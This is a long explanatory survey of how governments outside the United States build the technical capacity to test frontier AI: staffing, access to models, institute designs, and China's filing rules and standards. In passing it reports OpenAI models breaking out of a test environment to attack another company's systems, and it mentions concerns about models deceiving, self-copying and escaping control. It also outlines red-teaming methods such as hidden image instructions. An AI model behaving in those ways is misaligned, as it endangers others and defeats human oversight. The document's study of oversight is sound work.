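# Technical capacity for overseeing frontier AI in governments outside the United States

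## What technical capacity to oversee frontier AI consists of

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the newest systems from the American companies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To oversee these models, a government has to find out what they can do, how they behave and how well their safeguards work. Technical capacity is a government's own ability to do this and to judge what others report about the models. Governments began to set up dedicated bodies for this work in late 2023. Outside the United States and China, nearly all of these bodies study models that foreign companies build and control.

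### Terms

The term "frontier AI" has no fixed boundary because the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for governing these models, applied the term to highly capable models that might be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. Under that definition, a model can drop out of the category when society's defences improve, while more efficient algorithms reduce the computing power needed to build a dangerous model. The paper offers no definition precise enough for a binding law. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the World Internet Conference in China, still defined frontier AI by capability, with no threshold for model size or training compute. It also extended the term to agents, AI systems that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, so a team that equipped itself to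 test chatbots now has much more to test.

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards work. Testers might give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or try to get it to explain how to make a chemical weapon.

Safety institutes, the state-backed bodies that study and test advanced AI under various official names, mainly carry out evaluations. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, finds that the British, American and Japanese institutes all began as technical bodies inside government, with a clear mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. Besides testing, they did research, worked on standards and cooperated with one another.

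Pre-deployment access is permission for an outside body to test a model before its public release. With black-box access, testers send the model inputs and read its outputs, as a customer would. White-box access also lets them examine the model's internal workings. *AI Safety Institutes*, a 2024 essay on the OECD's AI policy site, also distinguishes between access before and after tuning, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds. Testers who see only the tuned version may learn little about what the model could do if someone removed its refusals.

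### Capacity and legal power

Technical capacity is separate from legal power, which is the authority to demand information, require tests or stop a release. A government can have much of one and little of the other.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has the technical capacity to evaluate frontier models, but it cannot compel any company to give it access to one. Its evaluations before release have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee warned in *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe.

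On 2 August 2026, the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act, gained powers to demand documents, evaluate models and request access to them, with fines of up to 3% of a company's global turnover. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models then had 36 people, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* (2026).

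Other counts differ, partly because they cover different parts of the office. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, relayed Commission figures from before August of more than 140 staff in the whole office and over 40 in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counted 71 people in the two units that enforce the rules, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, and the office is well short of that on any of these counts.

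The EU's AI Office has some technical expertise as well as legal powers. According to the European Commission, the office spent the year before August in technical discussions with developers about how they assess and reduce risks. But its legal reach has grown faster than its staff, and many other governments show a similar pattern. Qiao and colleagues assessed the readiness of 24 countries, using public information up to 31 August 2026, and found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical safety and evaluation. The assessment would miss any testing that governments do in secret, so the gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks.

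### The working parts

Technical capacity has six parts: people, money, computing power, access to models, testing methods, and a route to decision-makers. The table draws mainly on the AI Security Institute (AISI), which publishes an unusually full account of its own capacity. The staff and budget figures appear to predate July 2026, when *Machinery of Government changes* (Cabinet Office, 2026) announced AISI's move to the Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of British government.

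| Part | What it is for | What AISI has |
|---|---|---|
| People | Designing tests, running them and interpreting the results | More than 100 technical staff |
| Money | Salaries, equipment, grants to outside researchers | £66 million a year |
| Computing power | Running models and large numbers of tests | Priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities |
| Access to models | Having the right model to test, early enough to matter | Pre-deployment access by agreement with companies |
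| Testing methods | Turning a worry about a model into a measurement that others can repeat | Its own evaluation software, Inspect, which is free for others to use |
| Route to decision-makers | Getting findings to people who can act on them | Backing from the Prime Minister's office and a place in the Cabinet Office |

An evaluation that affects a decision needs all six at once, so the weakest part tends to limit the whole. In September 2026, for example, the White House asked the leading American developers to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, and access returned only after 17 days, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri. AISI had the same staff, budget and computers as before, but it lacked the newest models, and hiring more engineers would not have provided them. On 12 October, the government confirmed in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps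 up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) that evaluations of the latest models were under way.

The main constraint can also change over time. In the months before August 2026, the EU's AI Office struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, according to The Next Web. Now that the office has the legal power to request access, a shortage of staff to use it may limit oversight more. A body with both staff and access can still lack expertise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the strains in AI governance, cites AISI's findings that models could complete cybersecurity tasks at the level of professionals with more than ten years' experience. Testers with less expertise in a subject than the model may miss what it has done, or fail to think of the test that would show it.

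The weakest-part rule has exceptions, because some parts can stand in for others. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a government can test one without the developer's permission if it has the computing power to run it. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A government with no access agreements can therefore learn a fair amount about the frontier, but some months late, after the period when a warning about a new model would be most useful.

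### Why governments want experts of their own

Developers test their own models and publish long reports on the results. Reading these reports would cost a government very little, but the companies choose what goes into them. In *Bridging the Expertise Gap*, a policy brief for the Canadian AI institute Mila, von Knebel calls this danger information capture: companies can bury a regulator in complex material or share only selected evidence, and a regulator that cannot check for itself comes to depend on the firms it oversees. In one of the brief's examples, Boeing lobbied for the privilege of certifying its own aircraft, and critical safety problems with the 737 MAX then went unnoticed.

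There are also more ordinary reasons. Developers follow no common evaluation standard, so results from two companies may not be comparable, and some tests relevant to national security involve secrets that only authorised government bodies may handle, as *AI Safety Institutes* notes. Another reason is timing. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, who leads on AI in the European Parliament, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

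Contractors could do the checking instead. Whether that would be enough depends on how much a government must already know to use what it buys. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, examined a similar question in business, asking why some firms profit from outside research and others do not. They used "absorptive capacity" to mean a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, take it in and apply it, and argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. People learn by connecting new facts to old ones. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, Lisp, much more effectively than students who started with Lisp. Firms that do their own research are likewise better at understanding and using other people's.

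If the same holds for governments, a team that has built its own hacking tests will be better at judging a company's hacking results, because it knows where such tests go wrong. Cohen and Levinthal also considered gatekeepers, the few specialists who follow outside developments and translate them for colleagues. They thought a handful of gatekeepers might not be enough, because colleagues need some background to understand the translation, and in a fast-changing field it is hard to know in advance who will need which information. One brilliant scientific adviser in a ministry of generalists would face this problem. The theory also implies that an organisation that fails to invest early may later be unable to catch up, because new knowledge builds on existing knowledge.

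This theory was developed for profit-seeking firms. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts over 10,000 publications that cited it in its first 20 years, but there is much less evidence from public regulators. *Regulatory Capacity* (2026), a study of American regulators facing gene therapies and self-driving vehicles, found that public bodies use some of the same strategies as firms. They also spend their own resources on raising expertise outside their own organisations, which firms mostly don't do, by bringing specialists together and helping to start new work. AISI's free software and research grants look like examples of this. No one has yet tested the theory on frontier AI, so it seems best to treat it as a good reason to expect in-house knowledge to matter, but not to rely on it for how much is needed.

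### The case for buying expertise in

The case for relying on outside experts is that most people with deep knowledge of frontier models work for the companies that build them, at salaries few governments can match. A small country may never recruit a full team, and even a large one has little use for a permanent specialist in every branch of biology. An outside panel is quick and cheap to set up. A secondment, in which a company or university lends someone to government for a fixed period, brings in recent experience that a career official could hardly acquire. The European Commission's *Article 92* page explains that EU law already lets the Commission appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. Cohen and Levinthal's work supports part of this argument, since they counted knowing who knows what, inside and outside the organisation, as a form of knowledge.

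The usual worry is that borrowed experts will favour the industry they came from or hope to join. The evidence von Knebel collects is mixed. Some studies find that companies prefer to hire regulators who were tougher than average, which would reward independence. Others find that commissioners who later took industry jobs grew friendlier to industry in their final year in office. Panels can also favour industry. The EU's expert group on AI ethics had four ethicists among its 52 members, and it dropped the idea of red lines for some uses of AI.

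A more basic objection is that the government loses the contractor's knowledge when the contract ends. Von Knebel concludes that outside expertise can deepen a government's dependence if the institution retains none of it. Someone in government also has to choose the contractor, specify the test and notice when the answer is poor, which takes the same knowledge the contract was supposed to replace. Contractors can therefore greatly extend what a competent team can do, but they are a bad substitute for having one. Nobody has established with data how small the permanent team can be before it can no longer use contractors well.

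### Governments without a leading developer

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that most of the strongest models come from companies headquartered in the United States or China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. The EU is hardly better placed, because although the French company Mistral competes, Europe has no developer that leads the industry, according to The Next Web. China is the only government outside the United States that clearly has leading developers within its jurisdiction.

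Other governments' access depends on foreign companies and ultimately on a foreign government. The United States had delayed the UK's access to some models, and after the interruption of September 2026 the committee's chair asked ministers in the House of Commons how the UK could reduce the risk in that relationship. A domestic industry also gives a government people to hire. AISI opened an office in San Francisco partly to be near potential recruits.

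Law also gives these governments less leverage, because a company that dislikes a country's rules may be able to keep its products out. The British business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, used this argument in December 2026 to reject compulsory independent testing. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports the warning that rules made by Britain alone could restrict its access to technology developed overseas. Less than three weeks earlier, the committee had listed the lack of legal powers over model access among ten critical gaps in British AI safety. Reynolds's fear is plausible, but Britain has not tried such a law. The EU has accepted the risk that companies will withhold products, but its market is much larger.

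Technical skill gives such governments another kind of influence. AISI passes its findings to developers, who use them to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. A company that gets useful results from a testing body has a reason to keep giving it access, even where no law requires this.

### Chronology

- **2023.** The British government sets up a taskforce on frontier AI, which becomes the AI Safety Institute (now AISI) in November. The same month Britain hosts an international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and the United States announces an institute of its own.
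- **May 2024.** At a second summit, in Seoul, ten countries and the EU announce an international network for AI safety. On 28 May a committee of British MPs praises the new institute's growing team but voices "major concern" that it cannot get access to developers' future models, as Research Professional News reported.
- **2 August 2025.** The AI Act's duties for providers of the most advanced models begin to apply in the EU, a year ahead of the power to enforce them.
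- **2 August 2026.** The EU's enforcement powers take effect. On 24 August the AI Office sends developers its first formal requests for information, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

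## How governments set up their technical bodies

A government that wants to test frontier models first has to decide where its testers will work. It can put them in a ministry, place them in an existing agency or laboratory, pay outside researchers, or ask several organisations to work together. The choice determines who gives the testers instructions and which tasks they must ask others to do. Governments have found it easier to set up a technical body than to build the systems that should surround it. Fewer than 30% of the countries that Qiao and colleagues assessed had stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing near misses.

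The table lists the safety institutes of eight governments. It leaves out the EU's AI Office, which is mainly a regulator.

| Institute | Created | Where it sits | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK (AISI) | November 2023 | Science department; move to the Cabinet Office announced in July 2026 | Research unit inside a ministry |
| Japan | February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Coordinating secretariat |
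| Singapore | May 2024 | Digital Trust Centre, Nanyang Technological University | Unit in a university |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI) | Unit in a public laboratory |
| Canada | November 2024 | Industry department, with research through CIFAR | Funder of outside researchers |
| France (INESIA) | January 2025 | Spread across four existing organisations | Federation |
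| India | January 2025 | IndiaAI Mission, a government programme | Hub with partner institutions |
| Australia | Announced November 2025 | Industry department | Research unit inside a ministry |

### A research unit inside a ministry

When the British government turned its AI taskforce into AISI, ministers placed it in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, where it answered to them directly. *The global AI safety institute network, explained*, a September 2024 survey by the think tank Centre for Future Generations, describes the idea as a "startup within government". Officials staffed and ran it using flexible methods from the COVID pandemic. The taskforce published its first progress report 81 days after naming its leader, and by then Yoshua Bengio, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, had joined its advisory board.

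The AI Security Institute (AISI) does much of its technical work itself. Its staff design tests, write the software for them and run them on new models. They also study safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of July 2026 compared open-weight and closed models on cyber tasks. The most capable open-weight model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

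AISI cannot fine a company or block a release, so ministers, regulators or the developers themselves have to decide what to do about its findings.

The form depends heavily on the goodwill of ministers, who created AISI without a law and can redirect it without one. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* counts two shifts in AISI's mandate within 15 months and attributes them to political rather than technical decisions. In the second, in February 2025, the government removed bias and freedom of speech from AISI's remit, according to Kore and Dhawan's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*. AISI's evaluation software gives some protection, since anyone can keep using it whatever happens to the institute. The lack of a founding law also helped AISI start quickly, and ministers most recently used their freedom to move it closer to the centre of government.

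Australia adopted the same form late. It joined the planned International Network in May 2024, but two months later *AI Safety Institutes* still listed it among the members that had yet to announce a dedicated body. In November 2025 the government announced an institute inside the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, to open in early 2026. Its job is to monitor and test advanced systems and to advise existing regulators, which keep their legal powers. A late entrant can save time by using the free testing software that Britain and Japan have released, but it still has to build its own relations with developers.

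### A coordinating secretariat

Japan's prime minister, Fumio Kishida, announced an institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. The government set up a secretariat rather than a laboratory. It placed the secretariat in the Information-technology Promotion Agency, an existing body under the economy ministry and the Digital Agency, and put a council above it.

According to a July 2026 overview by the Japan AI Safety Institute (2026), the Cabinet Office leads a council that reviews government policy on AI safety, in which 12 ministries and agencies take part, including the police and the agriculture ministry. A steering committee under the institute's executive director assesses projects, and the secretariat carries them out. The executive director, Akiko Murakami, holds the post part-time and is also chief data officer of the insurance group Sompo.

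Partners do much of the Japan AI Safety Institute's research. The institute has agreements with its host agency and four national research organisations, and it published a list of their projects in September 2025 (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025). The National Institute of Informatics develops open Japanese language models. It also works on automated red teaming, in which software attacks a model as an adversary would, over several turns of conversation. RIKEN, a large scientific research institute, studies the principles behind attacks that fool AI systems.

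The secretariat began with written guidance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy noted in October 2024 that Japan planned to use other countries' research and tests and had ruled out doing its own research and development.

The Japan AI Safety Institute has since moved towards testing. In March 2025 it added a full worked example to its red-teaming guide, showing an attack on a system that looks up documents before it answers. But companies needed specialist knowledge and much trial and error to turn such guides into tests, according to the institute's *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2025* (2026). In September 2025 the institute therefore released free testing software with ready-made data.

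By 2026 the institute was publishing results for named models. One test scored models' ability to write attack code on a 16-point scale. GLM-5.2 averaged 2.80 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 5.22, according to *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* (春夏冬, 2026), an article on a Japanese news site. The institute judged the open-weight models' ability to be limited.

On 30 October 2026 Japan's AI safety institute published a test of the next version, GLM-5.3, which it could run without an agreement with Z.ai. 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026) reports that the new model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's. If the scale was the same, an open-weight model had caught up with Opus 4.8 on this test, and "limited" would no longer be a safe description.

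In March 2026 the secretariat had six teams, none of them named for evaluation. By July it had three, including one for evaluation and research. In its AI plan of December 2025, the cabinet had called for technical evaluation of models and for about twice as many staff.

A secretariat like this can bring people together on a scale that most research units could not manage by themselves. Nearly 500 people attended a meeting in May 2026 on its project to build safety benchmarks for AI used in Japan. The project has eight subcommittees, which work on subjects from bias to AI agents. More than 30 organisations have joined the secretariat's working groups on robotics, healthcare and other uses of AI.

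The Japan AI Safety Institute describes itself as a "virtual organization" whose members work under different information policies and in different computer environments. It says that these differences, along with several layers of governance, make it hard to respond flexibly and promptly. This would be a particular problem in a confidential test of an unreleased model, because the partners would need common rules before they could share anything.

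The institute's small staff also covers a wide range of work. In March 2026 it had about 30 people, including part-timers, who had produced handbooks on data quality and for companies' chief AI officers as well as material on testing. The institute says its users absorb safety guidance more easily when it comes with help in using AI. This is probably true, but the broader work leaves fewer people to study frontier models.

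Japan may soon need quicker answers. Its AI law of May 2025 lets the government investigate AI providers and give them guidance, and the institute plans to provide technical support for some investigations. On 27 November 2026 a government panel outlined a bill to add penalties and strengthen the state's authority, according to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026), a Jiji Press report. The bill would also require providers of advanced AI services to take measures against cyberattacks. If parliament passes it, someone in government will have to judge whether those measures work. The institute is an obvious candidate, but its structure would make the job difficult.

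### A unit in a public laboratory or university

South Korea and Singapore based their AI safety institutes in existing research organisations. South Korea opened its institute in November 2024 inside ETRI, a large government-funded laboratory for electronics and telecommunications. In May 2024 Singapore designated the Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre it had funded since 2022, as its safety institute.

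A host laboratory already has buildings, computers and administrators, and its researchers do not have to become civil servants. An adapted institution can also move quickly, as Singapore's did. By September 2024 Singapore had red-teamed a frontier model, according to the Centre for Future Generations, while the EU's AI Office, which also grew out of existing structures, had not yet appointed a head for its safety unit.

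The Singaporean centre concentrates on research, including how to test models, design them safely and trace the origin of AI-generated content. It leaves much of the contact with industry to the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, and to the AI Verify Foundation, which works on testing tools. The agency hosts an international red-teaming challenge, and Japan brought private security companies to the January 2026 round. In June 2025, the centre published a detailed report on how to evaluate language models across languages. This is a sensible subject for a multilingual country, since a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language.

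The South Korean institute does both policy research and model evaluation. On 8 and 9 October 2026, it held its first joint technical workshop with Japan's institute, with 30 participants. The Korean team presented its work on multimodal red teaming, according to 春夏冬. This means attacking models that handle images or sound as well as text, for instance by hiding an instruction in a picture. Japan's published worked example covers only text, so its institute could learn from the Korean team. The Japanese institute's public notice doesn't describe the Korean method in detail, so outsiders cannot judge from it how good the method is.

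The drawback of basing a technical body at a university is its distance from decision-makers. The centre has to rely on a sponsoring agency to pass on its findings, whereas staff inside a ministry can deliver theirs directly. Its researchers may also care more about publishing papers than about answering a minister's question within days.

A government can also rename a laboratory without changing what it does. In 2024 IAPS could not tell whether Singapore's centre had taken on the functions of a safety institute. The reports and tests since then suggest that it has, at least in part.

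### An institute that funds outside researchers

Canada's government promised C$50 million for a safety institute in its April 2024 budget and opened it within the industry department that November. The institute pays others to do much of the research. CIFAR, a Canadian organisation that funds university scientists, runs a programme for projects that researchers propose, and awarded its first grants in 2025. The National Research Council, the federal government's own laboratory, handles work that the government directs.

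Grants suit a country with strong university researchers and few frontier developers, and they also reach people who would not take a government job. IAPS suggested that institutes might specialise to avoid duplicating work, with Britain and Canada using their experts to advance research.

Grants are less useful when a government needs answers about a dangerous new model within days, because an academic project may take years. A developer's agreement to share a model with a government also may not cover the professors whom the government funds. As Cohen and Levinthal's work on absorptive capacity would predict, officials who only read the final reports will learn less than the people who ran the experiments. The second stream, through the National Research Council, keeps some of that experience inside the state.

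The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, published before the Canadian institute opened, argued that an institute inside a single department would have limited authority and reach, and that Canadian departments already found it very hard to share data with one another. It suggested partnerships across government, incentives for companies to take part in tests, and possibly legal powers under a planned AI law. The bill for that law died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, soon after the institute opened.

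### A federation of existing agencies

France took a first step in July 2024 with an AI evaluation centre run by Inria, the national computer science institute, and LNE, the national testing laboratory. They planned to develop new tests and hold regular evaluation campaigns. In January 2025 the government formed INESIA, the national institute for AI evaluation and security, by bringing the two together with ANSSI, the cybersecurity agency, and PEReN, a state team that analyses digital platforms.

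INESIA's members do its technical work with their own staff, without forming a new legal entity. The secretariat for defence and national security, which serves the prime minister, steers INESIA jointly with a directorate of the economy ministry. In 2025, the members together took part in the International Network's third joint test, which was on AI agents.

France already had people who could attack computer systems, certify measuring equipment and write machine-learning software. A federation could use them without competing for the few specialists on the market. It also avoided the duplication that IAPS feared when new institutes overlap with existing bodies.

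But every member has other duties, so if a serious cyberattack hits French hospitals, ANSSI's engineers will be busy with that and a model evaluation will have to wait. There is little public evidence on how often this happens in France. The nearest comparison is Japan, where partners with different rules and several layers of governance slow the work down, even though Japan has a secretariat with its own teams. A federation is probably better suited to planned tests than to urgent ones.

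The two steering bodies may also have different priorities, since one is responsible for national security and the other for French business. IAPS had already noted in 2024 that France gave more weight to innovation than the early safety institutes did.

### A hub with partner institutions

*From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) reported that India was still holding public consultations on an institute in October 2024. In January 2025 India's IT minister announced a hub-and-spoke design. A small hub within the IndiaAI Mission, the national AI programme, coordinates the work, and universities and other partners carry out the projects. In 2025 the mission chose projects on detecting deepfakes, finding bias in AI systems and testing their security.

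India's design resembles Canada's but has a different purpose. India's partners work mainly on harms that AI is already causing there, and the projects chosen reflect a wish to use AI widely in public services. IAPS had expected something similar. It predicted that a second group of institutes, more interested in innovation and the benefits of AI, might appeal to developing countries, and it mentioned Indian concerns with health, education and agriculture.

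This gives India a broad base of researchers at low cost. It does less to prepare the government for frontier AI, because work on deepfake detectors is little help in judging whether a new model can plan a cyberattack. The hub would also need strong technical staff of its own to find and fill gaps between the partners' projects.

India still has political standing in the field. It hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, and the International Network met there at the same time. But the Japan AI Safety Institute's July 2026 list of the network's ten participants did not include India, and this absence may limit what India's institute learns from the others.

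### The first wave, two years later

The word "institute" covers so many arrangements partly because governments copied an early model and then adapted it. IAPS described that model in October 2024, calling the British, American and Japanese institutes the "first wave". These institutes had no regulatory powers or complicated bureaucracy, and they did not have to handle every AI issue. IAPS thought their small size and narrow purpose let them keep up with a technology that changes much faster than most subjects of policy.

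Much of that description is now out of date. Even then, only Britain had published significant work on concrete evaluations. Japan now publishes its own, although IAPS had expected it to rely on tests from elsewhere. The idea of a small body free of bureaucracy also fits poorly with Japan's account of its layered governance, and seems to have described Britain's body better.

The British and American bodies dropped "safety" from their names, and in December 2025 the members of the International Network agreed to rename it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

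IAPS thought Japan might specialise in governing computer chips because of its place in the semiconductor supply chain, but the suggested division of labour has not happened in that form. Japan's institute has worked on benchmarks, robotics, healthcare and cyberattacks, and both it and AISI tested GLM-5.2. This overlap can be useful, because two teams using different tests are more likely to catch each other's mistakes, and IAPS itself pointed out that redundancy can be an extra line of defence.

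### Do institutes without powers get more cooperation?

For institutional design, the most important argument in the IAPS study is that companies can be more open with a purely technical body than with a regulator, because a model shared with a regulator may become evidence for a future penalty. On this view, a government should leave regulation to another agency and let its institute concentrate on science.

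IAPS based this conclusion on reasoning, not measurement. Its main evidence was that the British and American institutes, neither of which could regulate, had arranged early access to new models. The Centre for Future Generations had a similar worry about the AI Office, which has to win companies' trust while enforcing rules against them.

Events in 2026 offer some support for this. AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and found that its jump in cyber capability was among the largest AISI had seen, while the AI Office had trouble getting access to the model at all. But AISI also had a larger technical team and had worked with the developers for several years, and either of these, rather than its legal role, could explain the difference in access.

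Japan's AI Safety Institute has no regulatory powers either, but by March 2026 that had evidently not been enough to secure joint model evaluations with companies. The institute had signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic in October 2025. In March 2026, it noted that its British and American counterparts were evaluating models with companies, and wrote that Japan still needed to explore such cooperation. It signed a memorandum with OpenAI that May.

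AISI's own history supports the same conclusion. In 2024 the Schwartz Reisman Institute reported criticism that Britain's voluntary approach had led to "very limited buy-in" from companies. Cooperation later improved a good deal even though AISI never gained legal powers, so something else must explain the improvement.

The quality of AISI's work is probably one reason developers chose it. Some told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose AISI because it did the best work, not because it was first. This evidence is anecdotal, and companies have reason to flatter a body that tests their products, but their explanation fits the fact that AISI's findings help them fix their safeguards.

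The prime minister's influence probably helped too. Kore and Dhawan write that Rishi Sunak, who held the office at the time, personally secured promises of early access from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

IAPS also weakened its own argument by noting that companies may cooperate with an institute because they expect tougher rules if they refuse. In that case, the institute's friendly relationship with companies depends on another part of the state being willing to impose rules, and a government that credibly ruled out regulation might find developers less helpful. Conversely, IAPS warned that a comfortable voluntary arrangement could reduce support for regulation where it was needed.

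The case for putting experts and regulatory powers in one agency is therefore stronger than AISI's early success suggests. Such an agency can write rules that make technical sense and use its powers when a company refuses to cooperate. However, companies may share less with its experts informally. IAPS accepted the advantages but did not try to judge whether they outweigh this drawback.

The evidence so far favours a weaker version of its claim. An institute may lose some goodwill by having regulatory powers, but it gains little by lacking them, and its skill and its government's standing seem to matter more. A better test would follow one body before and after it gained powers. The AI Office, which gained them in August 2026, could be studied this way, as could Japan's institute if the new bill gives it a part in enforcement.

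## China: a government with leading developers at home

China's best models come from domestic developers, who work under Chinese law. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, can examine a chatbot before its public release, whereas AISI has to negotiate for that kind of access. But the Chinese regulator seems to have used its access mainly to look for forbidden content, while most published Chinese work on dangerous capabilities comes from research laboratories. How much the Chinese state knows about frontier AI therefore depends partly on whether the laboratories' findings reach the regulator.

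### Filing a public AI service

China's July 2023 rules require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for any generative AI service that could sway public opinion. In practice, the requirement covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators. Zou's *Navigating China’s regulatory approach to generative artificial intelligence and large language models* identifies the safety of information content as a particular concern of the rules.

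The rules say little about how filing works. Bit Wise, in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, pieced the process together from official documents and from interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024:

1. The company registers its algorithm in a system that dates from 2022. This is largely a formality.
2. For a public service, a second and much harder filing follows. The company tests its own model and submits a report on the results, its user agreement, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
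3. The company opens test accounts for the provincial branch of the regulator, so that officials can question the model before launch.
4. If the answers do not satisfy the officials, the company adjusts the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds.
5. The regulator announces the successful filing. It appears to stay in contact with the company afterwards.

The lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded documents to Beijing. Some also said that the regulator had outsourced its tests to other agencies, but Bit Wise could not identify the agencies. If the tests were outsourced, the people who learn most from questioning the models may not be officials.

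Scholars have disagreed about whether this amounts to a registration or a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang cited lawyers who saw many companies merely registering their assessments. Matt Sheehan found that officials withheld acceptance until they were satisfied that a model was safe. Bit Wise's interviews mostly support Sheehan. They indicate that a company cannot formally fail but can be stuck in repeated rounds of testing for a long time. The difference matters for technical capacity because officials have to form a view of a model only if they decide whether to accept it.

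The number of models is straining the regulator. By August 2024 it had accepted 190, and one lawyer said it was struggling to keep up and might reserve the full process for high-risk models. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence count of nearly 1,000 Chinese large language models. AppInChina, which sells compliance services, says in *What is China's AIGC Filing?* that full filing now applies to models a company develops, fine-tunes or runs itself, while applications go through a lighter procedure. This probably saves officials from retesting the same model in every app that uses it.

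### What the national standard tests

The national standard *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, 2026) took effect on 1 November 2025 and sets out how developers should test their models. It lists 31 risks in five groups: content that violates "socialist core values", discrimination, commercial violations, violations of other people's rights, and inaccurate or unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medical information. Its main tests have numerical pass marks.

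| What the developer checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | 1,000 questions judged by people and 1,000 by software, from a bank of at least 2,000 | 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Refusal of forbidden questions | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Willingness to answer permitted questions | 300 questions, from a bank of at least 500 | Refuses no more than 5% |
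| Training data | 4,000 items of each type (such as text or images) judged by people, and 10% of the data by software | 96% acceptable when people judge, 98% when software does |

The permitted questions cover subjects such as China's political system, its history, gender and health, so a developer cannot pass by making the model refuse everything sensitive. The developer must update the question banks at least once a month, which helps the tests keep up with content rules that change with politics.

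Developers write the questions and run the tests themselves. In *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, an explainer on the 2024 draft, Bit Wise reported that developers could hire an outside agency instead but almost none did. The standard is not legally binding, but regulators may ask for more than it requires. NetEase, a Chinese technology company, advised developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions and show a refusal rate of 97%, because provincial offices often demanded higher scores. NetEase sells help with compliance, so it has an interest in making regulators sound strict.

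None of the 31 risks is about helping someone build a biological weapon, hacking into a computer network or escaping human control. In an earlier version, a technical document of February 2024 (reproduced in English in AGORA's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*), the standards committee told developers to submit a safety assessment with their filing. According to Bit Wise, the committee also asked them to pay attention to whether models could deceive people, copy themselves, write malware or help create biological and chemical weapons. The document included no tests for these abilities, and the draft standard that followed in May 2024 omitted the passage.

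The draft's tests were also easy to pass because each scored the model's answer to a question, without requiring testers to try to trick the model into misbehaving. The final standard kept this format for its scored tests, although it also tells developers to check for hidden backdoors and monitor users' inputs for attacks. A model could therefore pass with a high score and still give dangerous help to a persistent user.

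The regulator's own tests may go further, but it has published nothing about what they cover. All the insiders Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would come first.

### Newer rules on agents and loss of control

Since 2024 Chinese guidance has moved much closer to the concerns of AISI and the American laboratories. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines telling developers of AI agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk, as The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports. China's standards also let developers commission outside safety assessments, and envisage outside researchers testing open models.

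The main source of this guidance is TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which also administers the content standard. Its AI Safety Governance Framework has appeared each September since 2024. The first version said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. The second added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence, along with a principle of "preventing loss of control".

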